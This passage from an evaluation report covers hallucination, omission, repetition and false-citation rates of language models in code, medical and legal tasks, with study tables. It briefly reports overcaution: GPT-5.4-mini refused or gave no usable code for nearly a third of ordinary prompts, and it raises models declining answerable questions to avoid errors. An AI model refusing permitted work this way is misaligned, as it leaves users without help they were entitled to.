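| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
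| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model in the same family, on every measure in the table. Churilov found no explanation for this.

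Package hallucination rates are far higher when the user names a nonexistent package. In Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2 invented fewer than one in 20 of the packages it mentioned, but in Dasu and colleagues' study it went along with all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. In one case, it wrote installation commands, a list of options and a security tip. An evaluation would miss this weakness if none of its requests named a nonexistent package.

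### Why a repetition count can mislead

On the trivia lists that did not ask for a set number of items, the larger Pythia models repeated 41% fewer facts than the smaller ones (9.7 per list instead of 16.4), but they hallucinated more than twice as many. Counting both kinds of failure, the improvement was only 18%, from 19.3 failures per list to 15.9. An evaluator who measured repetition alone would overstate the improvement and miss the increase in hallucinated facts, which readers are less likely to notice than repeated ones.

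Counting repetitions would catch even fewer failures in many newer models. In Dasu and colleagues' study, only 1.5% of the hallucinated responses were degenerate, a label that covers repeated text, placeholders and missing answers. In 66% of the hallucinated responses, the model presented made-up content confidently and without warning.

Prompt echoing had no simple link with model size in Okulska and colleagues' tests. Counts of other failures can also be misleading. The SCARECROW study counted few contradictions in GPT-2 Small's output, but that may only be because the text was incoherent.

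A fair comparison across model sizes needs prompts that include a source, questions about real subjects without a source, and questions about invented subjects. For each group, the evaluator should report how many answers were correct, repetitive or unsupported, and how many prompts the model declined to answer. The questions about real subjects also show whether a model avoids inventing things only by declining questions it could have answered.

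## Medicine, law and other specialised domains

The same failures occur in hospitals and law firms, where they are harder to find and can do more harm. Sources are long and full of rare terms, and documents often have to follow a fixed template. Good examples to put in a prompt may be scarce. Privacy rules can prevent a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company, which favours small models that run on its own computers.

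Annotators usually have to be experts, and their time is expensive. Two experts spent a total of about 170 to 250 hours annotating *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of legal agents. In *Gavel* (2026), annotating one long summary of a court case took about an hour. Many evaluations therefore skip the hardest questions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

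### Discharge notes in a Swiss hospital

*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. The researchers ran open models on a hospital's own computers to write German discharge notes, which summarise a patient's stay. Each few-shot prompt contained four notes that a senior physician had picked for the same type of case, such as planned chemotherapy. Nine physicians then rated 150 notes, five for each of 30 cases, giving up to 5 points for each of nine qualities.

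The table also shows ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a note shares with the one a doctor wrote.

| Model and method | Median rating (9 to 45) | ROUGE-L, simple cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B, no examples | 28 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, four examples | 32 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | 33 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8×22B, four examples | 30 | 0.21 |

Four examples raised the median rating by four points, and fine-tuning on more than 1,000 notes per type of case added only one more. But fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L more than the four examples did, probably because the model learned the hospital's usual phrasing.

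The one-point difference is weak evidence because the physicians often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33). When two physicians compared the same two models, they preferred the same one in 62% to 74% of cases; chance agreement would be 50%.

The study gives no hallucination rate because physicians rated freedom from hallucinations, one of the nine qualities, from 1 to 5 instead of counting errors. They also compared the notes with all the relevant information in the patient's file, but the models had received only the dates of the stay, the history of the illness, and the diagnoses and procedures. A physician could therefore have given a note a lower score for leaving out information the model was not given.

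In a separate test, four other doctors tried to tell the fine-tuned model's notes from human ones and were right 51.7% of the time. Good style is therefore not evidence that a note is accurate.

### Valid format, missing numbers

Small local models can also fail to produce the format that hospital software needs. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to improve the wording of 70 hospital admission notes without changing any clinical facts. The models had to return each result as JSON with four fields. The prompts contained no examples, and each model processed every note three times.

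When only a written instruction specified the format, 19% to 21% of Mistral-7B's outputs in each run were still invalid after a second attempt. When the software enforced the format, all 630 outputs from the three models were valid at the first attempt. Mistral's chat template may explain part of its problem, because it had no separate place for system instructions, so the researchers had to put them in the user's message. Doing the same with a Llama 3 model raised its share of invalid first attempts from 1.7% to 7.9%.

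Many of the valid outputs had lost numbers from the original note. With the format enforced, Mistral-7B kept a median of 70% of the numbers, a medical version of Llama 3 8B kept 43% and the general version kept 33%. The general version kept fewer numbers with enforcement than without it, and its edited notes shrank from about the length of the originals to 85% of that length.

A missing number could be a dose, a date or a laboratory value, but some numbers counted as missing may still be in the text. The program counts the number in "5 mg" but not in "5mg", so it records a missing number when only the space was deleted. The count is therefore most useful for choosing which notes an expert should read first.

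In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation* (2024), Heilmeyer, Böhringer and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write reports for a German eye clinic. Two senior physicians both judged 95 of 102 reports usable with at most minor changes. Three of the other seven ended in loops, including one that repeated the instructions for an eye ointment 26 times, even though the researchers had chosen a decoding method that reduces repetition. Two left out the main diagnosis or part of the treatment, one gave the wrong time for the next appointment, and one was blank because the patient's appointment had not taken place. The loops are obvious from the report alone, but finding a missing diagnosis requires comparing the report with the patient's record.

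### Why omissions need their own label

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing 25 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then looked for anything clinically relevant that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

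The per-note figures in the table are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination and omission percentages are not directly comparable, because a transcript is much longer than a note and contains many sentences that nobody needs to record. The notes had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but the notes still had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An evaluation that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

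The rate of 1.47% is an average over good and bad setups. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations, compared with nine for a structured prompt without the extra step. Major omissions also rose, from 24 to 47.

A later version of the structured prompt told GPT-4 to include all important negative findings and to record whether the patient had drug allergies, among other changes. With these changes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, but the hallucination counts are too small to rule out chance.

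The researchers conclude that a model using their best prompts can make fewer errors than people. The advantage is smaller than their figures for major errors suggest. When minor omissions are also counted, notes produced with the two best prompts left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, compared with about four in human-written notes in an earlier study.

Omissions were also the most common error in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026). Thirty-one clinicians each answered 33 questions about the content of 30 summaries. The summaries were of Dutch discharge letters that a physician had altered to protect patients' identities. The table shows the results for some of the sections.

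| Section of the summary | Correct | Missing information | Irrelevant details | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 83.7% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Follow-up | 80.0% | 11.2% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Conclusion | 68.4% | 25.9% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Medication | 67.8% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| All sections | 77.5% | 15.6% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Most of the medication hallucinations concerned whether the patient should start, stop or change a drug, not the drug itself. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not on the discharge list. GPT-4o marked it "unchanged", and some clinicians called this a hallucination.

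The clinicians often disagreed about content, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.22. Ambiguous instructions such as "show temporary medication" caused some of the disagreement in the medication section, because clinicians had different ideas about what belonged in the summary. Agreeing on the meaning of each instruction with a few clinicians before the run would avoid some of these disagreements.

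### Does domain training reduce failures?

Training a model on specialised text can reduce some failures and add others. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models further on 7.3 million German medical documents. They then merged each result with its original model to restore its ability to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 checked 216 answers from each model for 14 kinds of failure, including hallucination, omission, repetition, ignored instructions and language mixing. It judged each kind separately, so one answer could count as more than one kind of failure.

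In both 7-billion-parameter models, hallucinations, omissions, repetition and contradictions became less common, but answers became wordier. Other effects depended on the original model. The number of answers with typos fell from 118 to 41 in the Qwen model but rose from 85 to 125 in the Mistral model. The Mistral model also mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12. The 24-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

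The same Mistral model's average accuracy on four German medical benchmarks rose from 50% to 56%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the language mixing. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's failure labels by hand, so smaller changes in the counts may be unreliable, but judging errors would not easily explain a rise from 12 to 207.

Only part of the gain in accuracy came from medical knowledge. Doll and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on an equal amount of general German web text, less than 1% of it medical. Before merging, this text produced a little under half the accuracy gain that the medical documents did.

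Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a smaller and older model, Llama-2-7B, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. GPT-4 sorted Llama-2-7B's answers to test questions into three groups by comparing them with reference answers.

| Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 43.9% |
| Correct, with extra details | 37.8% |
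| Wrong | 18.4% |

The failure rate is 18% if the extra details in the middle category are acceptable and 56% if they are not. The reference answers omit these details, so comparing answers with the references cannot show whether the details are true. An expert would have to check them separately.

The model had learned the style of the documentation better than its contents. It correctly described 20 of 23 functions whose names make their purpose clear, such as "add_data", but only three of 16 others. The researchers then tested whether it could name the right function for a task. It named nine functions correctly, but when it had to pick each of those nine from five options that included similar made-up names, it was right only once. Random guessing would have been right about twice.

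The study did not test the model on the same questions before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning reduced or added failures. To measure the effect, an evaluator has to run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and check every type of failure, including those that were rare before.

### Extracting names from scientific texts

In named entity recognition, a model finds names and terms in a text and assigns each to a category. In *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, Volkanovska (2025) tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models on scientific texts about climate change and biodiversity, using prompts with three to five examples. Average F1 scores were low, at 0.27 to 0.41 for the prompts she analysed. To find out why, she sorted the wrong answers by whether the extracted text was an entity in the reference data and whether its category was on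 the list of categories.

| | Category on the list | Category not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Text is a reference entity | Source of confusion | New category |
| Text is not a reference entity | Possible candidate | Pure noise |

She also counted the entities that the models missed. These are omissions, which F1 combines with the other errors.

Invented categories were rare. On the biodiversity texts, the two larger models never gave a real entity an invented category, and the two smaller ones made up six. The smaller models also produced 56 cases of pure noise. Some invented categories were misspellings, such as "climate-impats", or contained Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. In a general error scheme, all of these would count as ignored instructions.

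The possible candidates are harder to interpret because some may be correct. The reference data labels "GCM", short for General Circulation Model, as a climate model in some sentences but not in others. Some models wrote "WRF-UCM" where the source has "WRF - UCM", which exact matching counts as an error. Other candidates were clearly wrong, such as names of people labelled as organisms. A program can check whether the extracted words occur in the source once spaces are removed, so that an expert only has to decide whether they belong in the category.

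### False citations in law

Legal citations are a convenient test for hallucination because an expert can look them up. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models cited in their answers. In the "few-shot with law" setting, the prompt contained the text of relevant laws as well as examples.

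| Model | Prompt | Correct citations | False citations | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Zero-shot | 445 | 236 | 34.7% |
| o3 | Few-shot | 397 | 177 | 30.8% |
| o3 | Few-shot with law | 426 | 126 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 91 | 12 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 123 | 16 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot with law | 149 | 17 | 10.2% |

The examples alone made little difference. o3's drop from 34.7% to 30.8% could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's rate barely changed. Adding the text of the law helped o3 more clearly.

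Comparing only the share of citations that were false leaves out how many correct ones o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave. Without examples in the prompt, it gave almost five times as many correct citations as GPT-4o and about 20 times as many false ones. Which model is more useful depends on whether somebody will check every citation.

Real citations can also mislead. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns of answers that misstate what a court decided or credit a legal standard to the wrong authority. A program that only checks whether a case exists would miss both errors. Searching for documents before answering does not eliminate hallucination either. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that did this still hallucinated more than 17% of the time.

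Law students can do some of this checking. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of Vietnamese law, two students independently labelled each of 480 outputs using nine error categories that legal experts had helped refine. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.72, and the group then discussed every disagreement.

### What a domain expert must decide

The six labels for the ferry example still work in a specialised domain, but an expert has to settle four questions before annotation begins. The examples in the table are invented.

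| Question | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the source? | The text in the prompt or the whole patient file | The case file or all law in force on a certain date |
| What must the output contain? | Allergies, current drugs, next appointment | Parties, outcome, deadlines |
| Which inferences are acceptable? | "No fever" from a temperature of 36.8 °C | "The parties settled" from a joint request to end the case |
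| What makes an error major? | It could change the diagnosis or treatment | It could change the advice or miss a deadline |

After that, a program can check for loops, broken templates and missing numbers, and a trained non-expert can check for prompt echoes, so experts can concentrate on unsupported content, omissions and how severe the errors are.

In medicine, the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt often describe other patients, so outputs also need to be checked for details copied from them. A copied drug or dose could look plausible in the new patient's note. A program can flag every number and drug name that appears in both the output and a demonstration but not in the source, which leaves a short list for an expert to examine.

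### Weighting errors by harm

The severity of an error depends on what a reader might do because of it. Asgari and colleagues graded major errors on a five-level scale, based on medical device rules, that considers both the injury and the number of patients affected. Severe injury with a quick recovery is "considerable" if it affects one patient and "major" if it affects several. By this logic, a wrong dose in a template that many doctors reuse is worse than the same mistake in one patient's note.

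In clinical notes, the treatment plan deserves particular attention because colleagues and patients act on it. Asgari and colleagues found more major hallucinations there than in any other section. They were especially concerned about false negations, which contradicted what had been said in the consultation and made up 29% of all hallucinations. In law, equivalent errors could be a wrong deadline or a misstated court decision.

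A weighted total can help to compare systems, but the weights should be chosen for the domain. Freitag and colleagues chose their 5-to-1 weighting of major and minor errors for translation, and there is no reason to assume it suits medicine. Under any weighting, fixing many minor errors can also cancel out one new dangerous error, so major errors should always be reported as a separate count. *Place Matters* (2025), in which two lawyers checked models' answers to legal questions, reports one hallucination rate for all errors and another for major ones.

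### Counting omissions

Omissions need a seventh label because the general scheme records them only when they break a stated requirement. The expert's list of required items makes them countable:

> omission rate = required items missing from the output ÷ required items present in the source

Suppose a patient's record contains 12 required items. One model's note states nine correctly and adds one unsupported claim. A second model's note states only four, all correctly.

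| | Unsupported claims | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| First note | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Second note | 0 of 4 (0%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The second note looks better if only unsupported claims are counted, but it leaves out most of what the next doctor needs to know. Leaving an item such as allergies out of the note counts as an omission only if the record includes information about it.
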